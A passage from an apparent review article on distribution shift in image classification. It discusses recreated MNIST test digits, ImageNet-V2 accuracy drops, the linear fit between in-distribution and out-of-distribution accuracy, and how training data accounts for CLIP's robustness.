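MNIST, a 1994 collection of handwritten digits, allows something close to the test that Recht and colleagues lacked. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recreated the test digits from the original archive of scanned forms. They adjusted the image processing until their versions of the known training digits matched the released ones to within 3 of 255 grey levels, apart from a few that were shifted by one pixel. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, had an error of 0.82% on the released test digits and 0.81% on the recreated versions of the same digits, so recreating them made almost no difference to the error.

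On the 50,000 lost digits, LeNet-5's error was 1.08%. ResNet-18's error rose from 0.41% on the released digits to 0.51% on the lost ones, and VGG-11's rose from 0.37% to 0.53%, so the two swapped ranks. The ranking was otherwise nearly the same, and the best model on the released digits was also the best on the lost ones.

These increases are small in percentage points but not in proportion, since VGG-11 made 43% more errors. On the probit scale, LeNet-5 lost about 0.10. An ImageNet network with 78% accuracy that lost as much would fall by about 3 points, close to the 3.6 that Engstrom and colleagues could not explain. The MNIST results alone therefore leave overfitting as a possible cause of that remainder. They do not establish it, because the released digits may simply be a little easier than the lost ones, which would lower every model's error on them. For example, half of the released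 digits come from only 48 people. However, Roelofs and colleagues found no general inflation of public scores on Kaggle, so an inflation of several points is unlikely here.

Yadav and Bottou also explain why reusing a test set affects rankings less than scores. Both classifiers in a comparison face the same easy and hard digits, so the chance effects of which digits are in the test set largely cancel out. For example, if two classifiers make 200 and 170 errors on the same 10,000 digits, they might differ on 50 of them, with the weaker one alone wrong on 40 and the stronger one alone wrong on 10. One can then conclude with 95% confidence that the stronger one is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after just 50 experiments, the confidence interval for the weaker one's error rate is 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the stronger one's 1.7%.

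### Images with several correct labels

Part of the ImageNet drop could come from how researchers score answers. A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a screen, which are all ImageNet classes, but top-1 accuracy counts only one of them as correct. If the new images contain more objects than the originals, models will lose more points for naming objects that are in the picture.

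In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models on both sets. Under the usual scoring, accuracy dropped by about 6 to 14 points. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1 point. They conclude that the drop is largely due to the scoring.

This conclusion depends on lists of valid labels from two different projects. The labels for the old images come from an earlier relabelling called ReaL, and those for the new images come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), by Anzaku's own group. About 16% of the old images and 48% of the new ones have more than one valid label in these lists. If the second project accepted extra labels more readily, more answers would count as correct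 on the new images only, making the drop look smaller than it is.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this happened to some extent. The same three people reviewed 40,683 old and new images and judged whether each of the 182,597 different answers from 72 models was right. Anzaku and colleagues cite the paper's estimates, based on samples of 1,000 images from each set, that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. This difference is much smaller than the one between 16% and 48%. When scored with the reviewers' labels, every model still lost 5 to 8 points on the new images. The usual scoring therefore exaggerates the drop, but probably by much less than the comparison of 315 models implies.

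### How people do on the same images

Shankar and colleagues also measured their own accuracy. Five of them practised on other ImageNet images, then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order, choosing among all 1,000 classes. They could consult a labelling guide and 100 training images per class, and typically spent 26 seconds on an image. Any valid label counted as correct.

| | Old images | New images |
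|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model, also trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Most accurate person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

None of the five people lost as much as one point of accuracy on the new images, and one did slightly better. Three had seen the images during the earlier review, though they then avoided the data for six months before practising. The other two lost just as little, so memory does not explain the result. With 1,000 images per set, each accuracy is uncertain by one to two points, so a small human drop is possible but one of 5 to 8 points is unlikely. Anzaku and colleagues note that it is unclear which version of the new set the images came from. The version affects how large a drop to expect, but not the comparison between people and models, since both labelled the same images.

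A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the same conclusion. Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the images that were hardest for models, about 5% of each test set. Four students did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and the group's average accuracy was 0.8 points higher on the new ones.

This may be compatible with the finding that workers select the new ImageNet images less often, because the two tasks differ. A worker who goes through a grid of 48 pictures for a few cents may miss a small or half-hidden object that a trained person with a guide will recognise. A lower selection frequency would then mean that the object is less obvious, even though the label is right.

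How much of the ImageNet drop is real therefore depends on what one takes it to measure. At most the unexplained 3.6 points, and probably fewer, are evidence that a decade of reuse had inflated the old scores. But models still lose 5 to 8 points when every valid label counts, on images that people classify almost as well as the old ones, so about half or more of the drop is a real loss of accuracy on slightly less obvious pictures. CIFAR-10 has no workers' votes that would allow a similar correction. The cause of its drop of 3 to 15 points remains unknown, though it is not overfitting to the test set.

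## The view that raising in-distribution accuracy also raises out-of-distribution accuracy

Models that did better on the original test sets nearly always did better on the rebuilt ones too. But a rebuilt test set is a mild shift, and Recht and colleagues tested mostly convolutional networks. Proponents of this view argue that, across many kinds of shift, whatever raises accuracy on images from the training source also raises accuracy on images from elsewhere by a predictable amount.

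Their main evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, including some on versions saved partway through training. The models included convolutional networks, vision transformers and much older methods such as logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture according to the most similar training pictures. The table shows how well a straight line on the probit scale fits the results. R² is the share of the variation in out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy that the line accounts for, so it would be 1 if every model lay exactly on the line.

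| Training source | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt set of Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later rebuilt set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, another benchmark with compatible classes | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
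| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the rebuilt set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Rendered objects (pose estimation) | Different lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
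| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

The satellite and wildlife images matter most for the general claim, because those shifts arise in actual use. The satellite models are tested on images from later years and scored on the region of the world where they do worst, yet the linear fit between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is almost as close as on a rebuilt test set. The wildlife results are weaker. Pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch, and among those trained from scratch, the line accounts for only about half of the variation.

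A high R² can also leave sizeable prediction errors for individual models, because R² depends on how much the models differ. Suppose the OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, the typical distance from the line is 0.5 × √(1 − 0.99) = 0.05, which is nearly 2 percentage points for a model with 70% accuracy. The line can therefore reliably separate a good model from a mediocre one, but may be unable to rank two good models that are one percentage point apart.

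### What moves a model along the line

Miller and colleagues also varied the training systematically, using CIFAR-10 as the source and CIFAR-10.2 as the shifted test set. They changed model size, regularisation (measures against overfitting) and the training algorithm's settings. They also tested networks after every pass through the training images, and trained models on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of those images. In each experiment the models stayed on the original line, with an R² of 0.99.

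A network that has just started training is therefore near the bottom of the line and climbs it as training goes on. A model trained on a small part of the data is worse on both test sets, but no worse on the shifted one than expected from its in-distribution (ID) accuracy. The results were the same for CINIC-10, fog, the rendered objects and the satellite images.

A team that doubles its training set with more images from the same source, or switches to a better network design, should therefore gain accuracy on both test sets but no effective robustness. Even the older methods fall on the same line as deep networks on several of these shifts. This is surprising because nearest-neighbour classifiers work very differently from deep networks, so one might expect the two to fail on different kinds of unfamiliar image.

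### Why older theory predicts no line

The classical theory of learning under distribution shift limits how far a model's accuracy can change. For a model f, a training source D and a shifted source D′, a typical guarantee has the form

|accuracy of f on D − accuracy of f on D′| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d is some measure of the distance between the two sources. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event.

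This guarantee is very loose for ImageNet. Some models lost about 14 points on the rebuilt test set, so d must be at least 0.14. With d at 0.14, the bound only guarantees that an Inception v3 with 78% on the old images will score between 64% and 92% on the new ones. It would even allow AlexNet, with 56.5% on the old images, to score higher on the new ones than ResNet-152, with 78.3%. Miller and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind can make OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it to be nearly equal to ID accuracy. They observed that the two accuracies differ a lot, but that ID accuracy still predicts OOD accuracy.

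They therefore propose a different kind of statement, which they call the correlation property. For a given shift, there should be a single rising curve that converts any model's ID accuracy into its OOD accuracy, with a small error. They conjecture that for shifts such as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, the formula

OOD accuracy = Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b)

is correct to within one percentage point for every model trained by empirical risk minimisation on the source images. The numbers a and b depend on the shift but not on the model.

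The ImageNet results in the previous section illustrate this. A line through AlexNet (56.5% on the old images, 44.0% on the new) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%) has a = 0.94 and b = −0.305. For ResNet-152, with 78.3% on the old images, the formula gives Φ(0.94 × 0.782 − 0.305) = 66.7%. The measured accuracy was 67.0%.

The conjecture cannot hold for every possible model, because it is easy to build a counterexample. Suppose PNASNet gave its own answer half the time and a random label otherwise. This mixture would score about 41.5% on the old images and 36.2% on the new ones, where the line predicts 30.6%. It therefore has more than 5 points of effective robustness, although it is much worse than PNASNet on both test sets. Miller and colleagues think it is plausible that a version of the conjecture holds for all "useful" models trained only on the source images, but say they have no satisfactory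 definition of "useful".

### Support from later experiments

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, tested whether the pattern extends to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model gets further training on a new task. They took 100 models with 3 million to 600 million parameters, most of them pretrained on ImageNet or larger related datasets, and fine-tuned them on image collections with several styles or sources. In one collection, PACS, the models learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches and were then tested on art. Once accuracy on held-out images of the familiar styles was high enough, it correlated strongly with accuracy on the unfamiliar style.

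Naganuma and colleagues also compared the benefit of a better model with that of a special training algorithm. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar style or source. The results for ResNet-50 come from an earlier benchmark of algorithms designed to improve out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Collection | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best special algorithm | Larger vision transformer, ordinary training |
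|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

The special algorithms added 1 or 2 points, while the better models added between 6 and 25. This fits the view that general improvements help more than methods aimed at robustness. But the transformers had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet training set, so the comparison is equally good evidence that training data matters most.

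ImageNet accuracy also correlated strongly with accuracy on the unfamiliar styles after fine-tuning, with some exceptions. EfficientNets, a family of networks designed through an automated search for high validation accuracy, did worse than their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Some newer training recipes for ResNets raised ImageNet accuracy but often lowered accuracy on the unfamiliar styles. Naganuma and colleagues suspect overfitting to ImageNet. However, the same models followed the usual trend when tested directly on shifted versions of ImageNet, such as ImageNet-A. The exceptions are therefore evidence against using ImageNet accuracy to predict results on a different task, where it is no longer strictly ID accuracy, but not against the trend between accuracy on ImageNet and on its shifted versions.

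Larger models did better in almost every family that Naganuma and colleagues tested, which raises the question of whether size brings robustness of its own. *CNS-Bench* provides evidence on this from more than 40 classifiers. Its test images come from an image generator that can apply a change gradually, such as adding more and more snow to the same scene or making it look more and more like a cartoon. It uses 14 such changes, eight of style and six of weather, at five levels of severity.

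The DeiT3 family of vision transformers comes in five sizes, all of which scored 91% or 92% on the generated images without any change. At the highest severity, accuracy rose steadily with size, from 77% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest. To separate size from ID accuracy, *CNS-Bench* uses a partial correlation, which is the correlation between size and OOD accuracy that remains after subtracting from each what ID accuracy predicts. Its value is the −0.36 given in the first section. With only five sizes the exact value means little, but the result shows no sign of a separate benefit from size.

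*CNS-Bench* also contains an apparent counterexample. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, has higher ID accuracy than a DeiT3 of similar size, but the benchmark rates it as less robust. The rating is a model's drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's drop on the same images, which is 0.69 for ConvNeXt and 0.61 for DeiT3. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell further because it started higher, but it still matched or exceeded DeiT3's at every severity, averaging 89% against 87%. Someone choosing between the two for accuracy on shifted images would still pick the one with higher ID accuracy.

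A harder test for this view is one designed to exploit spurious features. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut eight kinds of animals and vehicles out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background from other photographs. Li used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest way of assigning one background to each kind of object, which included putting airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea. Li then tested other classifiers on new photographs, leaving out any classifier whose accuracy changed noticeably when an object was pasted back into its own picture.

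For the 14 remaining classifiers, average accuracy fell from 50.3% with random assignments to 43.7% with the hardest one. Yet the correlation with ImageNet accuracy on the probit scale was 0.93, and the classifiers with the highest ImageNet accuracy tended to lose least. In 79 of the 91 pairs, one classifier was reliably ahead across all combinations of object and background. The hardest assignment did not clearly reverse any of these leads, although some classifiers swapped places by small margins.

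This is good evidence that a shift in backgrounds can lower accuracy without changing how classifiers rank, but the test was not especially demanding. Li deliberately chose classifiers that differ widely (ImageNet accuracy in the full pool of 40 ranges from 63% to 89%), and large differences are harder to reverse than small ones.

### Leading image encoders

Classifiers are now often built on image encoders, large networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. Researchers commonly compare encoders with a linear probe, in which they leave the encoder unchanged and train only a linear classifier on its output. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested their own encoder and eight others with linear probes trained on the ImageNet training images. Some of the nine encoders had learned from images with accompanying text, others from images alone.

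The table lists them by ID accuracy. All columns show accuracy in per cent except the last, which shows error on ImageNet-C, so lower is better there. The bottom row gives the rank correlation between each column and ID accuracy, calculated from these scores. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Encoder | ImageNet (ID) | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
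|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 | 27.1 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 67.1 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 29.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 64.0 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 33.0 |
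| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 64.0 | 71.6 | 69.7 | 31.2 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 56.5 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| *Rank correlation with ID accuracy* | | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The three encoders with the highest ID accuracy also rank in the top three on every shifted test set except ImageNet-C, and Franca ranks last on every test set. Size predicts OOD accuracy less well than ID accuracy does. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the nine encoders with 18 billion parameters, ranks in the middle.

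Among encoders with similar ID accuracy, the order on the harder test sets is much less predictable. AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP have the same ID accuracy but are 7 points apart on ImageNet-A. DINOv3 is only 1.1 points better than its predecessor DINOv2 on ImageNet but 12.6 points better on ObjectNet. SigLIP 2 is second on ImageNet and sixth on corrupted images. ID accuracy can therefore be used to identify the leading group, but not to rank encoders whose ID accuracy differs by a point or less.

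On ImageNet-V2, the nine encoders stay close to the old trend. All score slightly above the line through AlexNet (2012) and PNASNet (2018), by no more than about 2 points. The results are similar for the six smaller encoders compared in *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026). They rank in the same order on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, except that two encoders half a point apart on ImageNet swap places on ImageNet-V2, where they differ by 0.06 points.

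The model with the highest ID accuracy does not always have the highest OOD accuracy. Siméoni and colleagues list three supervised models trained on billions of labelled images. The best of them scores 89.5% on ImageNet, above all nine encoders, but 74.3% on ObjectNet, well below PEcore's 80.2%. The supervised models were tested with a slightly different procedure, which could explain small differences but probably not a gap of 6 points. The models were also trained on very different data, so the table cannot show how much of any encoder's OOD accuracy is due to its ID accuracy and how much to its training data.

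### What the holders of this view infer

One inference is that work to raise ID accuracy also raises OOD accuracy. Between AlexNet and PNASNet, accuracy rose 26 points on the original ImageNet validation images and 28 points on the rebuilt set, although researchers were mostly not aiming at robustness. Miller and colleagues add that a linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy on one shift makes it reasonable to expect one on similar shifts. The CIFAR-10 models, for example, show linear relationships on two rebuilt test sets and two other benchmarks.

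This also means that a method improves robustness, as distinct from accuracy, only if it produces models above the line. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to plot their models alongside ordinary ones and to report both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy.

Few methods have passed this test. Miller and colleagues report that earlier studies of ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and the satellite images found that adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), data augmentation and several other techniques did no better than ordinary training. They suggest that changes in network design may not reduce the accuracy drop either, but that better pretraining data sometimes can.

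They do not claim that the line holds everywhere. They found no clear line for random pixel noise on CIFAR-10 or for tissue images from a new hospital, and some zero-shot models were above the line. They do not think researchers should work only on ID accuracy, and they leave open whether raising it is the best way to raise OOD accuracy or just one that works.

Accuracy still drops out of distribution even when ID and OOD accuracy are closely correlated. PEcore scores 89.3% on the ImageNet validation images but 7.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2. According to the line through AlexNet and PNASNet, an ordinary model would need an ID accuracy of about 95% to score 89.3% on ImageNet-V2. Reaching that score through ID accuracy alone would mean eliminating more than half of PEcore's remaining errors on the validation images.

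## The view that training data, more than accuracy, decides robustness

Raising in-distribution (ID) accuracy moves a model along the line, but it does not explain why some models lie well above it. Proponents of the second view attribute most of those models' extra out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy to training data. If two models have the same ID accuracy and one has much higher OOD accuracy, they expect the main reason to be the images it was trained on, not its architecture, loss function or any robustness method.

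The first broad evidence came from Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used methods intended to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more images than the usual training set contains. On ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and frames from two video collections, the robustness methods mostly gave little or no effective robustness. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on extra data. The table gives the effective robustness of some of these models on ImageNet-V2.

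| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 | 2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images from Google's JFT | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. The last two models were trained on the same collection, yet only one is above the line, so a huge training set is not enough by itself to put a model there.

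The gains were larger on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, where extra data gave up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. But some robustness methods also helped there. Combining two augmentation methods gave 11.2 points, and one model with adversarial training reached 22.7. The claim that only data helps therefore holds better for photographs than for renditions.

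A model can have effective robustness and still be less accurate than an ordinary one, so Taori and colleagues define a second measure, relative robustness, as the change in OOD accuracy that a method causes in a given model. In one test, a model had to classify the hardest of several nearly identical video frames. Adversarially trained models had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. They did better on the hardest frames than their accuracy on ordinary frames predicted, but worse than models without adversarial training.

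Taori and colleagues trained models on subsets of ImageNet to find out what kind of extra data helps. Using between 1/2 and 1/32 of the images in each class lowered accuracy but left effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 unchanged, and so did using fewer classes. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments of Miller and colleagues. If extra data can lift a model above the line, it must differ in kind from the data the model already has.

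### How CLIP learns and classifies

Much larger gains came with CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each.

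CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of 32,768 pairs. For each image, the two networks together have to pick out its own text from among all the texts in the batch. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the lists for image i and text j, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The probability that text j belongs to image i is then

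exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ),

where the sum runs over all texts in the batch and τ is a number that training adjusts along with the networks. The loss is low if the true text gets a high probability. A second term does the same in the other direction, picking the right image for each text. Losses of this kind, which pull matching pairs together and push other pairs apart, are called contrastive.

In zero-shot classification, a short text called a prompt, such as "a photo of a dog", describes each class. CLIP chooses the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image.

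Radford and colleagues compared their best model, a large vision transformer, with a ResNet-101 that has the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
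| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The difference on ImageNet-A is the least informative because its filter particularly disadvantages networks similar to the ResNet-50, such as ResNet-101. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so CLIP's 88.9% there does not mean that it classifies renditions more accurately than photographs. Neither ObjectNet nor ImageNet-Sketch uses a filter like ImageNet-A's, and CLIP leads on them by 35 to 40 points. Over seven natural test sets, the CLIP models reduced the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by up to 75%, although further training on ImageNet removes much of this advantage.

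*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) confirms that CLIP is more robust than standard models to natural shifts, but finds that it is generally no more robust on the other tests in the benchmark.

### Separating the data from the method

CLIP differs from a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in at least five ways: it was trained on more images, from different sources, with text instead of class labels, and with a contrastive loss, and it classifies using prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these possible explanations for CLIP's robustness separately. They took it as settled that size alone does not matter, because of the earlier experiments with subsets of a training set.

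To test the role of text, they needed images with both class labels and real captions. Many ImageNet pictures come from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images and named the result ImageNet-Captions. They trained one set of models on the captions with CLIP's method, and another on the class labels of the same images. Both sets of models fell on roughly the same line, far below the original CLIP. Starting from the original CLIP's text network, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

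The second experiment removed the text and kept the web images. It used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from these images without text, using a contrastive method called SimCLR. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. The two had similar effective robustness, although the SimCLR network had used language only to find class names in the images' text.

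Two possible causes remained:

- **Prompts.** Fang and colleagues varied the wording in more than a hundred ways, sometimes adding random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing its answers with random guesses had the same effect, as in the PNASNet example in the previous section.
- **The contrastive loss.** Networks that had learned from ImageNet images with SimCLR or other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

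Fang and colleagues conclude that the choice of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern across more datasets, where CLIP models trained on any of six web collections are robust to shifts from ImageNet but those trained on ImageNet-Captions are not.

The experiments are better at ruling out causes than at identifying one, because they compare entire collections and so cannot show which property of the web images is responsible. The models also had low accuracy. The best CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions alone, without added class names, had 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the experiments would have missed a benefit of language that appears only at higher accuracy. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found some sign of a benefit in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional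 Generalization?* They trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures of photographs and drawings. More varied styles made both kinds of model more robust, but CLIP was consistently ahead.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution

All of these comparisons use ImageNet accuracy as ID accuracy, but ImageNet is itself a shifted test set for a model trained on YFCC or other web images. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this favours web-trained models. These models are less accurate on ImageNet than on images like those they were trained on, so the line predicts too low an out-of-distribution accuracy for them, and an ordinary result looks robust.

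To demonstrate this, they held out some YFCC images as a second ID test set, with labels taken from the captions. They then plotted ImageNet-V2 accuracy against accuracy on each ID test set. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was on the horizontal axis, and mostly below them when YFCC accuracy was. Each group therefore looked more robust when ID accuracy was measured on the other group's test set.

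Shi and colleagues propose to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. With x and y for the two accuracies, the prediction is

logit(OOD accuracy) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c,

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). This is a plane instead of a line. Suppose that a = b = 0.5 and c = −0.5, and that two models both have 60% accuracy on ImageNet. The first, trained on ImageNet, scores 30% on the web test set, and the second, trained on web images, scores 60% there. The plane predicts an OOD accuracy of 33% for the first model and 48% for the second. A line based on ImageNet accuracy would predict the same value for both, and the 15 points between them would count as effective robustness.

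Shi and colleagues fitted such planes for ImageNet with YFCC and for ImageNet with LAION, a public collection of images and text from the web. The table gives average effective robustness, in points, on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

| Models | Using ImageNet accuracy only | Using both ID accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on ImageNet (same comparison) | −1.57 | 0.07 |
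| Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on ImageNet (same comparison) | −5.05 | −0.02 |

The second in-distribution test set also made predictions far more accurate. In the LAION comparison, R² rose from 0.22 to 0.98 on ImageNet-R and from 0.28 to 0.94 on ImageNet-Sketch.

These models were used to fit the planes, so averages near zero are partly expected. Shi and colleagues therefore also tested models that were not used in the fitting. Most of the apparent advantage also disappeared for CLIP models that another group had trained on LAION. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

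This result changes how one should describe CLIP's advantage but does not reduce it in practice. If two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on LAION will still classify many more sketches correctly. The result is compatible with the view that data matters most. Web collections contain drawings, so accuracy on a LAION test set may partly measure how well a model recognises drawings, which would make it a better predictor of accuracy on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues note that the usual OOD test sets may no longer be OOD for models trained on so much of the web.

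### Removing images that resemble the test images

Near-duplicates of test images in CLIP's training data had little effect on its measured accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of images from 35 test datasets. The median dataset had 2.2% of its images in the training data, and the overlap rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, with a maximum of 0.6. ObjectNet had no overlap because its images became public after the team had collected the training data.

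But a training image can help without being a copy of a test image. A web collection may contain a sketch of a dog that closely resembles a test sketch, while ImageNet contains hardly any sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They measured the similarity of two images by the cosine similarity between the lists of numbers a CLIP model computes for them. A model trained on LAION classified 69% of test sketches correctly if the training data contained a near-copy, but only 35% if it contained nothing similar.

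That comparison does not establish a cause, since typical sketches may be both common on the web and easy to recognise. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the images most similar to the test sets and trained CLIP again. They started with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the test image, so that the remaining collection was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. Across six test sets, this removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the total.

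| Test set | All training images | Similar images removed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.7% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50.2% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 72.9% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet | 44.0% | 44.4% |

Accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points on sketches and renditions and hardly changed elsewhere. In another run, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only the images too similar to ImageNet-Sketch. The resulting model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on the sketches. A model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on the sketches, so an advantage of about 30 points remained.

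The experiment removed the closest matches to the test images from the training data but left millions of other drawings. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the training data could still contain less similar sketches of dogs, as well as many sketches of cats and chairs. The experiment therefore rules out close resemblance to particular test images as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out exposure to sketches in general.

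### Removing whole styles

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these to train classifiers that could sort unlabelled images. They counted an image as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, as in a sketch, painting or graphic.

They estimate that between 8% and 14% of LAION images are renditions, compared with about 1% or less of ImageNet training images. After all the removals in the 2023 experiment, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were still renditions.

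They then built a training set of 57 million images, excluding renditions and ambiguous images. They set the classifier strictly enough that 98% of the validation images it accepted as photographs were photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on this set and on two others of the same size. It gives their average accuracy on five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions, from which misplaced images had also been removed.

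| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

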